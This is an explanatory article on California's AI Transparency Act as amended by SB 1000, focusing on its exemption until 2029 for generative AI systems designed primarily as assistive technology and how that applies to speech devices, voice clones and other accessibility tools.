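# The assistive technology exemption in California's AI Transparency Act (SB 1000)

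## What does the California AI Transparency Act require, and what did SB 1000 change?

The California AI Transparency Act is a state consumer protection law about where digital images, video and audio come from. It requires people and companies that produce generative AI systems ("GenAI systems" in the Act) to mark the media their systems make, so that anyone who later comes across a file can find out that an AI made it. A GenAI system is AI that can generate text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. California's Legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 with AB 853 and rewrote large parts of it in 2026 with SB 1000. SB 1000 also exempts, until 1 January 2029, GenAI systems whose main purpose is to serve as assistive technology, such as an app that speaks for someone who cannot speak.

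Legislators were concerned about deception. SB 1000, as published by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2026), opens with findings that list misinformation about public health, threats to elections, fraud and extortion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a staff analysis for a June hearing, describes examples. In Hong Kong, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after a video call in which a fabricated chief financial officer ordered transfers. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a candidate boasting of election-rigging spread days before the 2023 vote. The analysis summarizes California's response in three steps: label AI-generated content "fake", label a good share of real content "real", and show the labels prominently online. "Fake" is the committee's shorthand, since the statute's test is only whether a GenAI system created or altered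 the content, not whether the content deceives anyone.

### Three layers of duties

Each step of the plan has its own duties and starting date. Producers of GenAI systems came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) set their start for 1 January 2026, and its *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved it to 2 August 2026. Legislators chose the new date to match similar rules in the European Union, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). In Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European working group on marking say that the Californian law also helped them define and negotiate their own rules. Becker wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, though his press release gives a start date one day earlier than the statute's.

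The Act calls these producers "covered providers". They must put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in the media their systems make and give the public a free tool for reading it. As the technology news site TechInformed pointed out in August, the definition of a GenAI system includes text generators, but the duties apply only to images, video and audio.

From 1 January 2027, the Act will also apply to large online platforms, meaning social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to check the files they distribute for provenance data, which is information in a standard format about where content came from and how it has changed. They must tell users when they find this data, let users inspect it, and not knowingly remove it. AB 2713, a separate 2026 bill, proposed to extend the ban on removal to files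 that users download. Websites that offer AI models for download will have only one duty from the same date, which is not to knowingly make available a GenAI system that fails to place the required disclosures.

From 1 January 2028, the act also applies to makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders, for devices they first produce for sale in California on or after that date. To label real content as such, these devices must by default embed a latent disclosure with the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. Manufacturers must let users choose whether to include it.

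### What the hidden mark contains

A latent disclosure is information about a file's AI origin that software can read but a viewer or listener does not ordinarily notice. A manifest disclosure is a label that a person can readily see or hear, such as a caption across a video or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. SB 942 defined "latent" and "manifest". SB 1000 removed both definitions but kept the phrase "latent disclosure", so readers of the current statute have to infer its meaning.

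Suppose a company called Harbour Audio offers a narration app. A museum employee types a paragraph about a painting into the app and saves the result as a sound file. A visitor who plays the file hears only the narration, but the file has to convey the following.

| Required item | In the imagined file |
|---|---|
| Name of the covered provider | Harbour Audio |
| Name and version information of the GenAI system | Harbour Narrator 4.1 |
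| Time and date of creation or alteration | 12 November 2026, 10:42 |
| A unique identifier | A string of letters and digits |
| Whether the GenAI system created or altered the content | Yes, it created the narration |
| From 1 January 2029: whether the system is designed to primarily function as assistive technology | Not yet required; for this app, "no" |

Harbour Audio can write these facts into the file or include a link to a permanent web page that shows them. The list does not include the museum employee's name. The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with. It must work with the company's verification tool and either follow widely recognised industry standards or be interoperable with them. All of this applies only as far as it is technically feasible. This limit matters because the methods for marking files are still weak.

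The two main methods are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is a set of descriptors attached to a file, such as the camera, time and exact location of a photograph. A watermark is a marker embedded in the content itself, either visibly, like a logo, or invisibly, as a change too slight to notice. In the museum's file, metadata would travel alongside the sound, while an invisible watermark would be part of the sound. Metadata can expose personal information about whoever made the file. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two other problems with watermarks. Screenshot tools, compression software and ordinary image editors can remove them. A person can also forge one by feeding a genuine photograph through a GenAI system that returns it unchanged except for the mark, which makes the real picture appear artificial. Becker has compared the information in these marks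 to a "nutrition list" for content. The comparison fits their purpose, though the marks are easier to remove than a list printed on a package.

Providers must also offer a free tool, which SB 942 called an "AI detection tool" and SB 1000 calls a "disclosure verification tool". Anyone can upload a file or paste a link to learn whether that provider's system created or altered the content. The tool displays the provenance data it finds, but it must withhold personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed after being warned that it cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. Providers may not keep or sell personal information from the files people check beyond what compliance strictly requires.

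Each provider has to check only for content from its own system. If Harbour Audio's tool finds nothing in a recording, the recording may still have come from another company's software, or from Harbour Audio's own with the mark removed. SB 1000 eases this limit a little by letting a provider send users to a qualifying third-party tool, which could in principle read the marks of many systems.

### What SB 1000 changed

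Legislators had hoped to amend the Act before the producers' duties began on 2 August 2026, but SB 1000 became law about two months late. The Senate passed the bill 33–1 on 19 May, the Assembly passed an amended version 72–0 on 25 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 40–0 two days later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September as Chapter 861 of the 2026 statutes. It took effect immediately because it was an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote. The original rules therefore applied to producers from 2 August until the end of September. Anyone who had already sued over conduct in that period must drop the case if the conduct is lawful under the new text.

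SB 942 required producers to offer users the option of adding a visible label. SB 1000 removed that duty, though producers may still offer labels. The Senate's analysts recorded concerns that such labels would be easy to fake and would confuse people. Becker argued that labels teach the public to trust whatever lacks one. ForensicVB LLC, a company that supported the bill, passed on reports that offenders label real child abuse material as AI-generated in the hope that investigators will look elsewhere. These reports are a good reason to distrust labels but a weaker reason to repeal the option, since an offender can type a false caption whatever the law requires of software companies. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which otherwise welcomed the bill, objected that a visible label is still the quickest way for a consumer to learn where something came from. Without one,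 an ordinary listener has to know about the verification tool and use it, at least until the platforms' duties begin.

SB 1000 also ties the hidden marks more closely to common technical standards. SB 942 already required disclosures to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", although Becker said it had not required this of the embedded information. The problem SB 1000 addressed was that AB 853 told platforms to look for provenance data that complies with the specifications of an established standards body, while the Act's definition of provenance data mentioned no such specifications. A producer might have marked its files faithfully in a format that no platform would read. The new definition covers only data in a format that complies with or can work with those specifications. The statute names no standard, though ForensicVB cited the specifications of the Coalition for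 Content Provenance and Authenticity as an example.

SB 1000 also made a less noticed change to the duty to embed a latent disclosure. Under SB 942, the duty covered content that a GenAI system created. It now also covers content that a system altered, unless the change is a "minor modification", which is defined by a closed list that includes cropping, resizing, colour changes, file conversion and the removal of background noise from audio. Software that alters a real person's recorded voice in ways not on that list must now embed a latent disclosure in the result.

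SB 1000 relaxed the rules for licensees, the businesses that use another company's GenAI system under licence. The old Act required a provider to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee had disabled the marking. Law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new rules. A provider must tell each licensee about its obligations at the start. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee doesn't report, or its report shows that it did neither, the provider must inform the state Attorney General. Providers do not have to look for violations.

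SB 1000 also narrowed SB 942's exemption for products that provide exclusively non-user-generated video games, television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences". The exemption now covers only the video games. In August, the trade publication ComplexDiscovery observed that nothing in the Act prohibited the distribution of tools for removing provenance data. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the press release for the September signings, lists a separate measure against deleting digital watermarks, so the marks may now be better protected.

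### Why the user threshold matters for accessibility tools

SB 942 applied only to producers whose GenAI system had more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the Act now applies to anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a GenAI system that is publicly accessible in California. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) warned that the wider definition might bring more cases to the courts.

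The Senate's analysts explained the deletion by pointing to people who download and modify open-source systems. Under the old rule, someone could have offered a modified version of a freely available image generator to half a million people without becoming a covered provider. Becker also argued that current provenance standards are cheap to implement compared with developing a model. That argument works for a laboratory that trains its own models, but less well for a five-person company that builds a speech app on someone else's model, because the company didn't pay to develop that model.

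Many makers of specialised accessibility tools are probably more like the five-person company. An app for people who have lost their speech to ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that control the muscles, has few possible users, and few such products probably reach a million people a month. The bill analyses give no user numbers for these tools, so this is an inference, but it seems fairly safe.

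If it is right, most of these makers had no duties under the Act when the producers' duties began on 2 August. SB 1000 removed the user threshold that had kept them out and, on the same day, exempted any system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". A small company whose product fits that phrase has never had to mark its files, but its exemption now depends on what the product is designed to do rather than how many users it has. Small companies whose products fall outside the phrase now have the same marking duties as the largest AI developers in the state.

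## What exactly does the exemption say?

The exemption is a single sentence, section 22757.5(b) of the Business and Professions Code. Before 1 January 2029, the whole chapter that contains the Act "does not apply" to a GenAI system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". In the summary at the head of SB 1000 (copy on CalMatters), the Legislative Counsel's office described this as a delay in the Act's operation for such systems. "Delay" is arguably more accurate than "exemption", since the duties will apply to these systems from that date unless legislators change the law again.

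### Where the definition comes from

Section 22757.1(b) defines assistive technology as certain products and services. The products are items, pieces of equipment or product systems that people use "to increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities of individuals with disabilities", whether bought ready-made, modified or customised. The services are those that directly help a disabled person select, acquire or use such a product.

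The wording is much older than generative AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced it to section 19461 of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code, and the text of that section in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* is almost identical. Section 19461 is part of the law on a loan programme. According to Justia's *2009 California Welfare and Institutions Code* (2009), the state's Department of Rehabilitation guarantees loans of up to $50,000 so that people with disabilities, and parents of disabled children, can buy adapted vehicles or assistive technology. The department may also apply for federal assistive technology grants to support the programme, which is probably why California used the federal definition.

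Congress wrote the original definition in 1988, in a law meant to give disabled people better access to assistive technology. It covered products "acquired commercially off the shelf", according to ECTA Center's *Federal Definitions of Assistive Technology*. Congress had dropped "off the shelf" by 2001, according to an old copy of the federal code on Justia. California's text follows the shorter version.

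The current U.S. Code defines three terms. An "assistive technology device" is anything that people use to improve the functional capabilities of individuals with disabilities. An "assistive technology service" directly helps someone choose, get or use a device. "Assistive technology" means technology "designed to be utilized" in a device or service. California's definition of "assistive technology" combines the device and the service, so it depends on what people use a thing for. California's design requirement appears only in the exemption.

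The definition alone is very broad. A general chatbot that describes photographs to a blind person fits it, because the person uses the chatbot to improve a functional capability. This breadth did little harm in the loan programme, since borrowers also had to have a modest income, have a disability certified by a physician or the department, and need the technology to live independently. SB 1000 took the definition without those conditions, and the Act doesn't define "disability" either. The words "designed to primarily function" are therefore almost the only thing keeping general-purpose systems out of the exemption.

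Federal special education law excludes surgically implanted medical devices from its definition of assistive technology, but California's definition does not, so a system that turns signals from a brain implant into speech could still qualify. The half of California's definition that covers services could include a GenAI system built mainly to teach people how to use a screen reader, even if its instructional videos never substitute for anyone's own speech or sight. The exemption covers systems that generate images and video as well as sound.

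### How to read "designed to primarily function"

With the definition of assistive technology included, the exemption roughly covers GenAI systems designed so that their main function is to improve, maintain or increase what disabled people can do, or to help them directly with technology that does.

The exemption applies to a system, regardless of who uses it or why. Harbour Audio, for example, is the imagined company whose narration app a museum uses. If a customer with ALS types into that app to speak at a meeting, any file it makes must still carry a latent disclosure, because the app is a general narration product. A speech app that meets the test is exempt even when someone without a disability uses it to narrate a holiday video. If Harbour Audio released a separate speech app for people with ALS, the exemption could cover the new app, but the company would still have its duties for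 the old one.

The boundaries of a system are harder to determine, because the Act's definition of a GenAI system fits a bare model as well as a finished app. Suppose a small company builds a speech app on a general voice model licensed from a large developer. The app may be exempt, but the model is not, so the developer must still mark the model's output. If the mark is part of the sound, the app's audio will carry it too. The small company could ask for a version without the mark or remove the mark on its own. The developer would then have to decide whether the altered system still complies with the Act. If the altered system is exempt, the Act's requirements should not apply to it. A cautious developer may still refuse to allow the change, because it would be relying on its own judgement that another company's system is exempt.

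"Designed" refers to what the makers built the system to do. A general image generator does not qualify just because many disabled people find it useful, and a purpose-built communication aid still qualifies if some customers use it for something else. An earlier version of SB 1000 would have exempted products "primarily marketed and intended to facilitate accessibility for disabled individuals", provided that they prevented people from downloading or storing the output where feasible. The enacted text omits both the reference to marketing and the condition about downloads. A court could still treat a company's advertisements as evidence of what it designed, but advertising an unchanged general product as assistive should not count as design.

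The U.S. Code has a separate term, "universal design", for products that people with the widest possible range of abilities can use, including products that disabled people can use without assistive technology. A mainstream app with large buttons and good voice control fits that description. California did not copy the term into the Act, but the distinction supports the natural reading of "designed", which is that making a general product accessible doesn't turn it into assistive technology.

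Adapted models are a harder case. A company might further train a general speech model on recordings of people with cerebral palsy so it can turn their speech into a clearer voice. The definition expressly includes products that are "modified, or customized", which supports treating the adapted version as a new system with its own design. The text does not specify how much adaptation is enough.

"Primarily" allows secondary functions. The video game exemption in the previous subdivision is stricter, covering only products that provide "exclusively" non-user-generated games. Because legislators chose the looser word for assistive technology, a speech app should be able to include a tool for saving recordings, for example, without losing its exemption. A court could identify the primary function by counting features, measuring how much time users spend on each one, or finding which one brings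 in the money, and these measures can give different answers for the same app. The word "designed" suggests that the makers' plans should matter more than later usage figures, though heavy use for another purpose would make a company's account of its plans harder to believe.

The Act does not define "designed" or "primarily", and SB 1000 does not direct any agency to write rules about them. The courts will have to interpret both words, but they may get few chances to do so before 2029. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A listener who suspects that an app does not qualify for the exemption must persuade the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel to bring the case.

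### What an exempt provider no longer has to do

Because the whole chapter stops applying to the system, its provider has none of the Act's duties for that system. Most importantly, the provider does not have to put a latent disclosure in images, video or audio that the system creates or alters, or meet the requirements on permanence and industry standards for that disclosure.

An exempt provider also does not have to offer a disclosure verification tool. For a small company, this may save more work than not having to mark content. Without the exemption, a provider must let people use the tool from other software without visiting the provider's website. It must also collect comments on how well the tool works and use the relevant ones in any attempt to improve it. It may substitute a third party's tool only if that tool can read the provider's own marks.

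The exemption also lifts the data rules. Some of them protect people who check files with the tool, so they serve no purpose without it. Another rule in SB 1000, as Morrison Foerster noted, forbids providers to make access to the GenAI system itself conditional on personal information beyond what they strictly need to comply with the Act. Read literally, this could cause trouble for an app that makes voice clones (synthetic voices modelled on recordings of a particular person), because the app cannot work until its user supplies recordings. The exemption removes that problem, but it also removes a protection from disabled users, who may find it harder than other customers to give up a product that asks for too much personal information. California's general privacy law still applies to companies within its scope.

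Finally, an exempt provider that licenses its system to another business does not have to tell the licensee about obligations under the Act, respond within 72 hours to a non-compliant change, or report the licensee to the Attorney General. This applies only while the licensed system remains assistive technology. If a licensee turns a speech system into a general narration service and offers it to the public, the new service must qualify for the exemption on its own, and it probably would not.

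A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. There is no application, registration, certificate or official approval, and the provider need not tell its users or the state that it is relying on the exemption. A provider that misjudges its system owes the ordinary penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A false claim to assistive status carries a penalty ten times as high. A provider that is unsure can mark its files anyway, since nothing in the Act prevents an exempt provider from doing so.

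### Can a website offer an exempt model for download?

From 1 January 2027, a website that offers AI models for download breaks the Act if it knowingly hosts one that "does not place disclosures" under section 22757.3, the section on latent disclosures. The California Legislature added this rule in AB 853, and SB 1000 left it unchanged. Read literally, the rule seems to bar the site from offering an exempt speech model that places no disclosures, because the duty falls on the site, which is not assistive technology.

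The better reading is that the site may offer the model. Legislators exempted the system itself from the whole chapter, which includes the hosting rule. Section 22757.3 also requires no disclosures from an exempt system, so the model isn't missing any required ones. The literal reading would let a company run an unmarked speech app online but stop a website from distributing the model behind it, and nothing in the text of SB 1000 suggests that legislators wanted this. However, the hosting rule doesn't explicitly settle the matter, so a careful site may decline to offer the model to avoid becoming the test case.

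The site also has to work out which models are exempt. There is no official list, so it will mostly rely on what the uploader claims. The word "knowingly" protects a site that doesn't know a model leaves its output unmarked. It is less clear whether it protects a site that knows this but wrongly believes the model is exempt. The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Any violator of the Act owes $5,000 per violation, but the clause that makes each day a separate violation names only covered providers, large online platforms and makers of capture devices such as cameras and recorders. Morgan Lewis also lists only those three groups as targets for penalties, although the statute's basic liability clause is broad enough to include hosting sites.

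### The two months without an exemption

The Act had no exemption for assistive technology from 2 August 2026, when the producers' duties began, until SB 1000 became law on 30 September. The old exemption for games, television, films and "interactive experiences" would not have covered a speech app, because it applied only to products whose content did not come from users, and a speech app reads aloud what its user composes.

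An assistive system's position in that period therefore depended on its size.

| Period | More than one million monthly users | One million or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | No duties | No duties |
| 2 August to 29 September 2026 | Full duties under the original Act | No duties |
| 30 September 2026 to 31 December 2028 | Exempt | Exempt |
| From 1 January 2029 | Full duties | Full duties |

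The Act originally required a latent disclosure and the offer of a visible label. SB 1000 has since abolished that offer requirement. The old text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* let the user choose whether to include the visible label, so even in those two months the Act did not make anyone begin a sentence by announcing aloud that an AI was talking.

Section 22757.4(c) ends any lawsuit that a government lawyer had already filed over conduct the new law permits. In a suit over an assistive system, the court would first have to decide whether the system meets the new test. If it does, its failure to mark files in August is no longer a ground for the suit.

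The provision does not cover later suits. If a city attorney sued a large speech-app company over unmarked audio on 15 September, that case must end. But if the city attorney waited until 15 October to sue over the same audio, the wording of section 22757.4(c) would not stop the case. A court would have good reason to reject the later suit too, since it would be odd for legislators to forgive only the companies that officials sued quickly, but the court would have to look outside the subdivision for that reason. The gap probably matters little in practice, because only public lawyers could sue, they had about eight weeks, and few specialised assistive products are likely to have had more than a million monthly users.

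### Did AB 2713 change any of this?

AB 2713, the other 2026 bill on the Act, also became law on 30 September, as Chapter 856, but it does not change the exemption. The chaptered text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 2713*, 2026) amends only section 22757.3.1, which contains the duties of large online platforms. An earlier version would have raised the Act's ordinary penalty to $5,500, according to the bill's history on CalMatters, but legislators dropped that change. The bill's official summary still mentions the threshold of one million users and the "AI detection tool", but that passage describes the law before SB 1000 and does not restore either.

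AB 2713 does not require platforms to work out the origin of a file that has no provenance data, so an unmarked recording from an exempt speech app can appear without any notice that an AI made it. If the app's maker has chosen to mark the recording in a format that meets the standards, the platform must let users inspect the information about the system that made it, and must not knowingly strip that information when someone uploads or downloads the file. These duties apply even though the app is exempt, because they concern the recording.

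## Which accessibility tools does it cover?

The exemption probably covers speech devices and apps built for people who cannot speak, along with most other tools that generate sound or pictures specifically for disabled people. It does not cover general-purpose services, even those that disabled people rely on heavily. Many accessibility tools don't need the exemption, because they output only text or make changes too small to trigger the marking duty. These conclusions are interpretations of the statute's text. The exemption is about two months old, and there appears to be no Attorney General guidance or court ruling on it.

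Five questions sort most tools:

1. Is the tool a GenAI system that is publicly accessible in California?
2. Does it output images, video or audio, rather than only text?
3. Does it do more than a minor modification?
4. Did its makers design it primarily as assistive technology?
5. If they did not, do disabled people use it as assistive technology anyway?

A tool needs the exemption from marking only if the answers to the first three questions are all yes, and it gets the exemption only if the answer to the fourth is also yes. The fifth question has no legal effect, but it identifies the general-purpose products that disabled people depend on and whose makers must still mark the output.

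### Tools that need no exemption

Some accessibility tools don't generate content. Tobii Dynavox's *Discover a voice that feels like you* (2026) describes how people who are losing their speech can record favourite sayings and jokes to use later on the company's communication devices. Playing these recordings back doesn't make a device a GenAI system, because no AI creates or alters the sound. A board of picture symbols drawn by an artist is outside the Act for the same reason.

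The software behind a neural voice learns from recordings how a speaker sounds and then generates speech that the speaker never recorded. Its output resembles its training data, as the definition of a GenAI system requires.

Captions, written image descriptions and simplified versions of difficult documents are text, which the marking duty has never covered. As LexBlog points out, legislators took the word "text" out of the provisions that impose duties. Live Captions, which Apple (2025) describes as real-time transcription on the device, therefore never needed a mark. The subtitles that Apple (2026) announced in May for uncaptioned videos don't need one either. Subtitles could require a mark if software wrote them permanently into the picture, because the result would be an altered video and adding words is not on the list of minor modifications.

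Parts of the Act still apply to text-only tools. Anyone who produces a publicly accessible text generator is a covered provider, and the rule against demanding unnecessary personal information as a condition of access applies to text too. So does the duty to offer a verification tool, although a tool that checks images, video and audio would have nothing to find. On a literal reading, a captioning app designed for deaf people therefore still gains a little from the exemption.

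Minor modifications are the other large way out. The enacted text, as CalMatters reproduces it, lists eight:

- a change to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversions
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio

An app that enlarges a photograph and raises its contrast for someone with low vision stays within this list, as does hearing software that only removes background noise from a conversation. Neither has to mark anything, whether or not its makers designed it for disabled people. The bill leaves these edits out of a file's provenance information, which is convenient for makers of simple hearing and magnification tools. For the same reason, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy said the treatment of minor modifications still needed work, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy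 and Consumer Protection.

The list is closed, and only its last item is specifically about sound. The list does not mention making speech louder, slowing it down or boosting the frequencies that a listener hears badly. Most of this is ordinary signal processing without generative AI, so the Act doesn't cover it anyway. Newer hearing software is harder to classify. A program that picks one speaker out of a crowded restaurant is arguably just removing background noise, even if the "noise" is other people talking. A program that rebuilds syllables drowned out by noise is creating sound that the microphone never picked up, which goes beyond the list. A hearing aid maker would need the exemption for that function and would probably get it, but the maker of a general audio editor would have to mark the result.

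### Tools built for disabled people

Speech-generating devices are the clearest case for the exemption. The user types, taps symbols or selects them by looking at them, and the device speaks the message. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, describes Tobii Dynavox's TD I-Series as the most widely prescribed eye-gaze device of this kind. Tobii Dynavox's *AAC voice options* (AAC is augmentative and alternative communication, the field's standard term) lists more than 350 neural voices in 100 languages for people with conditions such as ALS, autism, cerebral palsy and aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The devices output new audio and their maker describes them entirely in terms of disability, so it is hard to see how they could fail the design test.

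Apps for ordinary phones and tablets can also qualify. Spoken's *New to Version 1.9.3* describes the Spoken app as helping people with aphasia, nonverbal autism and other speech and language disorders. Anyone can download the app, but who uses it doesn't change how it was designed.

A voice clone can also be purpose-built. In voice banking, a person records a set of prompts while still able to speak, and software builds a synthetic voice from the recordings. A relative or friend can record the prompts instead. According to Tobii Dynavox's *Acapela My-Own-Voice now included at no additional cost with qualifying TD Devices* (2026), buyers of the company's dedicated devices have received a free licence for one such service, My-Own-Voice, since 14 July 2026. If Acapela, the voice company behind the service, designed it mainly for people who have lost or will lose their speech, it is exempt in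 its own right, regardless of which device the voice is used on.

Some apps that turn impaired speech into clear speech recognise the words and have a synthetic voice say them, which creates new audio. Others convert the sound of the person's voice directly, which alters existing audio. Both go well beyond removing background noise, so either kind of app would have to mark its output if it were a general product, but one designed for people with cerebral palsy or ALS should be exempt. An app that only transcribes speech has no marking duty because it outputs text.

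A screen reader speaks the words, buttons and menus on a display for people who cannot see them. Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, can also describe images using Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, as Apple announced in May. A model first writes a sentence about the image, which needs no mark because it is text. A voice then reads the sentence aloud, and if that voice is neural, the result is generated audio. VoiceOver as a whole is for people who are blind or have low vision, so the exemption probably covers the audio if the screen reader counts as a system separate from the phone.

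A reading app can work much like a screen reader and still not qualify for the exemption. The National Federation of the Blind (2025) announced a partnership that brings ElevenReader, an app with AI voices, to blind readers across the United States. The app reads books, newsletters and users' own documents in a choice of voices, including those of celebrities. The voice company ElevenLabs, which makes the app, gives blind and low-vision people there free, renewable one-year licences. Making the app free for this group suggests that the company designed it for readers in general. If so, ElevenReader would have to mark its audio even when the listener is blind.

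The exemption covers video and images as well as sound, so automated audio description, sign-language avatars and picture-symbol generators can benefit from it. Disability Rights California, the advocacy organisation that asked for an exemption, had suggested one only for audio-based tools.

Audio description tells blind viewers what is happening on screen during gaps in the dialogue. Software that provides it creates audio, whether it generates the description from the film or reads out a script written by a person. A program designed for audio description should be exempt, but a general narration program with an audio-description setting should not be.

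If a model generates a signing avatar's movements, the result is synthetic video and the avatar needs the exemption. It should get it if its makers designed it for deaf people. An avatar that strings together recordings of a human signer may not be a GenAI system at all. A symbol generator built for people who communicate by pointing should also qualify, but a general image generator doesn't.

The table shows the likely results, including four hard cases.

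| Tool | Public GenAI system? | Image, video or audio? | More than a minor modification? | Designed primarily as assistive technology? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobii Dynavox device with neural voices | Yes | Audio | Yes | Yes | Exempt, but a supplier of general voices may still have to mark them |
| Acapela My-Own-Voice clone | Yes | Audio | Yes | Probably | Exempt |
| ElevenLabs clone for a person with ALS | Yes | Audio | Yes | No, though people use it that way | Must carry a mark |
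| Apple Personal Voice | Yes | Audio | Yes | Yes, if the feature counts as its own system | Probably exempt |
| Spoken with an ElevenLabs voice | Yes | Audio | Yes | The app is, the voice model is not | Spoken exempt, ElevenLabs must mark |
| App that turns impaired speech into clear speech | Yes | Audio | Yes | Yes, if purpose-built | Exempt |
| VoiceOver, including spoken image description | Yes, if the voice is neural | Audio | Yes | Yes, if it counts as its own system | Probably exempt |
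| ElevenReader | Yes | Audio | Yes | Probably not, though blind people use it | Must carry a mark |
| Automated audio description | Yes | Audio | Yes | Yes, if purpose-built | Exempt |
| Sign-language avatar | Depends on how it is animated | Video | Yes | Yes | Exempt if it needs to be |
| Picture-symbol generator | Yes | Image | Yes | Yes, if purpose-built | Exempt |
| Hearing tool that only removes noise | Perhaps | Audio | No | Makes no difference | No marking duty |
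| Captions, written image descriptions, text simplification | Yes, if generative | No, text only | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | No marking duty |
| Experimental speech implant | Probably not public | Audio | Yes | Yes | Probably outside the Act, and exempt if not |

### A general voice service with free clones for people with ALS

ElevenLabs is the hardest company to classify, because it gives away assistive technology on a large scale but assistive technology is not its main product. According to ElevenLabs' *Restoring voices, restoring identity*, people with permanent voice loss can apply for a free, renewable five-year licence. The company wants to reach one million people and values its commitment at $1 billion. The qualifying conditions in ElevenLabs' *Expanding access* include ALS, head and neck cancer and cerebral palsy. Applicants open an account and choose a nonprofit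 that supports people with their diagnosis in their region.

The service needs only a short recording of a person's speech. The *Voice banking services comparison chart* (2025) from the MND Association, a charity for people with motor neurone disease (a group of diseases that includes ALS), lists ElevenLabs among the voice-banking options and gives 30 seconds of speech as the minimum for an instant clone. One user, Sarah Ezekiel, had only eight seconds of sound from an old VHS tape. ElevenLabs reports that this was enough for her children to hear her real voice through a communication device made by Smartbox, an assistive technology company.

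The clone is plainly assistive for Ezekiel, but the design test applies to the system. ElevenLabs advertises an "all-in-one AI creative platform for content at scale", and its nonprofit partners plan to use the technology for an audio tour of a historic covered bridge district, Croatian documentaries and voiceovers for a martial arts club. People with voice loss receive a free licence to the ordinary Pro product. On any natural reading, ElevenLabs has to mark the speech they generate with it.

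The company could argue that each clone is a separate system, because the definition includes products that are "customized" and a synthetic copy of one person's voice fits that description. This argument probably fails. A clone cannot produce speech without the general model, and if every customized voice were a separate system, a customer's clone for advertisements would be one too. A stronger option would be to build a separate version for people with voice loss, with its own features and access. It is unclear whether a version that differs mainly in its name and customer list would count as a separate system, and a company that got this wrong could face the tenfold penalty for a false claim.

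ElevenLabs knows which of its accounts belong to people with permanent voice loss because it approved their applications. It could presumably stop marking audio for those accounts alone, but the Act doesn't allow this.

ElevenLabs chose to mark its audio before the Act's duties began. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher announced that the company was adopting an inaudible watermark from Google DeepMind, a change Sood (2026) reported in June in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*. The watermark is a sound pattern that differs for each file and remains after the clip is trimmed, sped up, stripped of metadata or converted to another format. ElevenLabs started with speech from free accounts and planned to extend the watermark to all its audio within weeks. Fletcher mentions no exception for people who use the service to speak.

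### An accessibility feature built into a phone

Apple's Personal Voice makes a synthetic copy of the user's voice on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 made one of iPhone's wildest, most unique features a lot better* quotes Apple describing it as a feature for "users at risk of losing their ability to speak". The article also recommends the feature to iPhone owners in general, and a popular YouTuber has demonstrated it. Healthy people clearly make copies of their voices out of curiosity, but that doesn't change what Apple designed the feature for.

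Whether the exemption covers an accessibility feature built into a phone depends on what counts as the "system." The Act defines a GenAI system as "an artificial intelligence that can generate" synthetic content, which describes the part that does the generating and not the device around it. On this reading, Personal Voice is a system with its own design and is probably exempt. Phones and their operating systems are not assistive technology in the relevant sense. If the Act treated either one as the GenAI system, no accessibility feature from a large technology company could qualify, even though a small company's app with the same function would.

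This reading is weaker when features share a model. Suppose a company used one speech model for its voice assistant, its navigation directions and its feature for people losing their speech. The AI that generates the audio would then be general-purpose, and the accessibility feature would be only one of its uses. The company could still argue that the system is the adapted voice, or the feature as a whole. The text neither confirms this nor rules it out.

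Live Speech, a related feature, speaks aloud what the user types during calls and conversations. Apple offers it to people who cannot speak or have a speech disability, but also to anyone who would "prefer to communicate through text", which might include someone with a sore throat or in a noisy room. The word "primarily" allows for such users, and two of the three groups that Apple names have trouble speaking, so Live Speech should pass the design test. The question of the shared model arises again, though, when Live Speech uses one of the phone's standard voices.

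### An assistive app running on a general-purpose model

Many assistive products rely on other companies to generate their speech. Tobii Dynavox gets its ready-made voices from Acapela and Microsoft and also accepts clones from ElevenLabs and another service, ModelTalker. Cboard (2025), a communication app, lets users create personal voices from old recordings through ElevenLabs. In each case, the exemption may cover the assistive product but not the company that supplies the voice.

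Spoken is the clearest example of this. A user who wants an ElevenLabs voice opens an ElevenLabs account and copies a key, a string of characters that identifies the account, into Spoken. When the user taps out a message, ElevenLabs' model turns the text into audio and Spoken plays it. Users can clone their own voice from a ten-second recording or have the model create a new one from a description. Some of the models also accept instructions about tone, such as "disappointed" or "upbeat".

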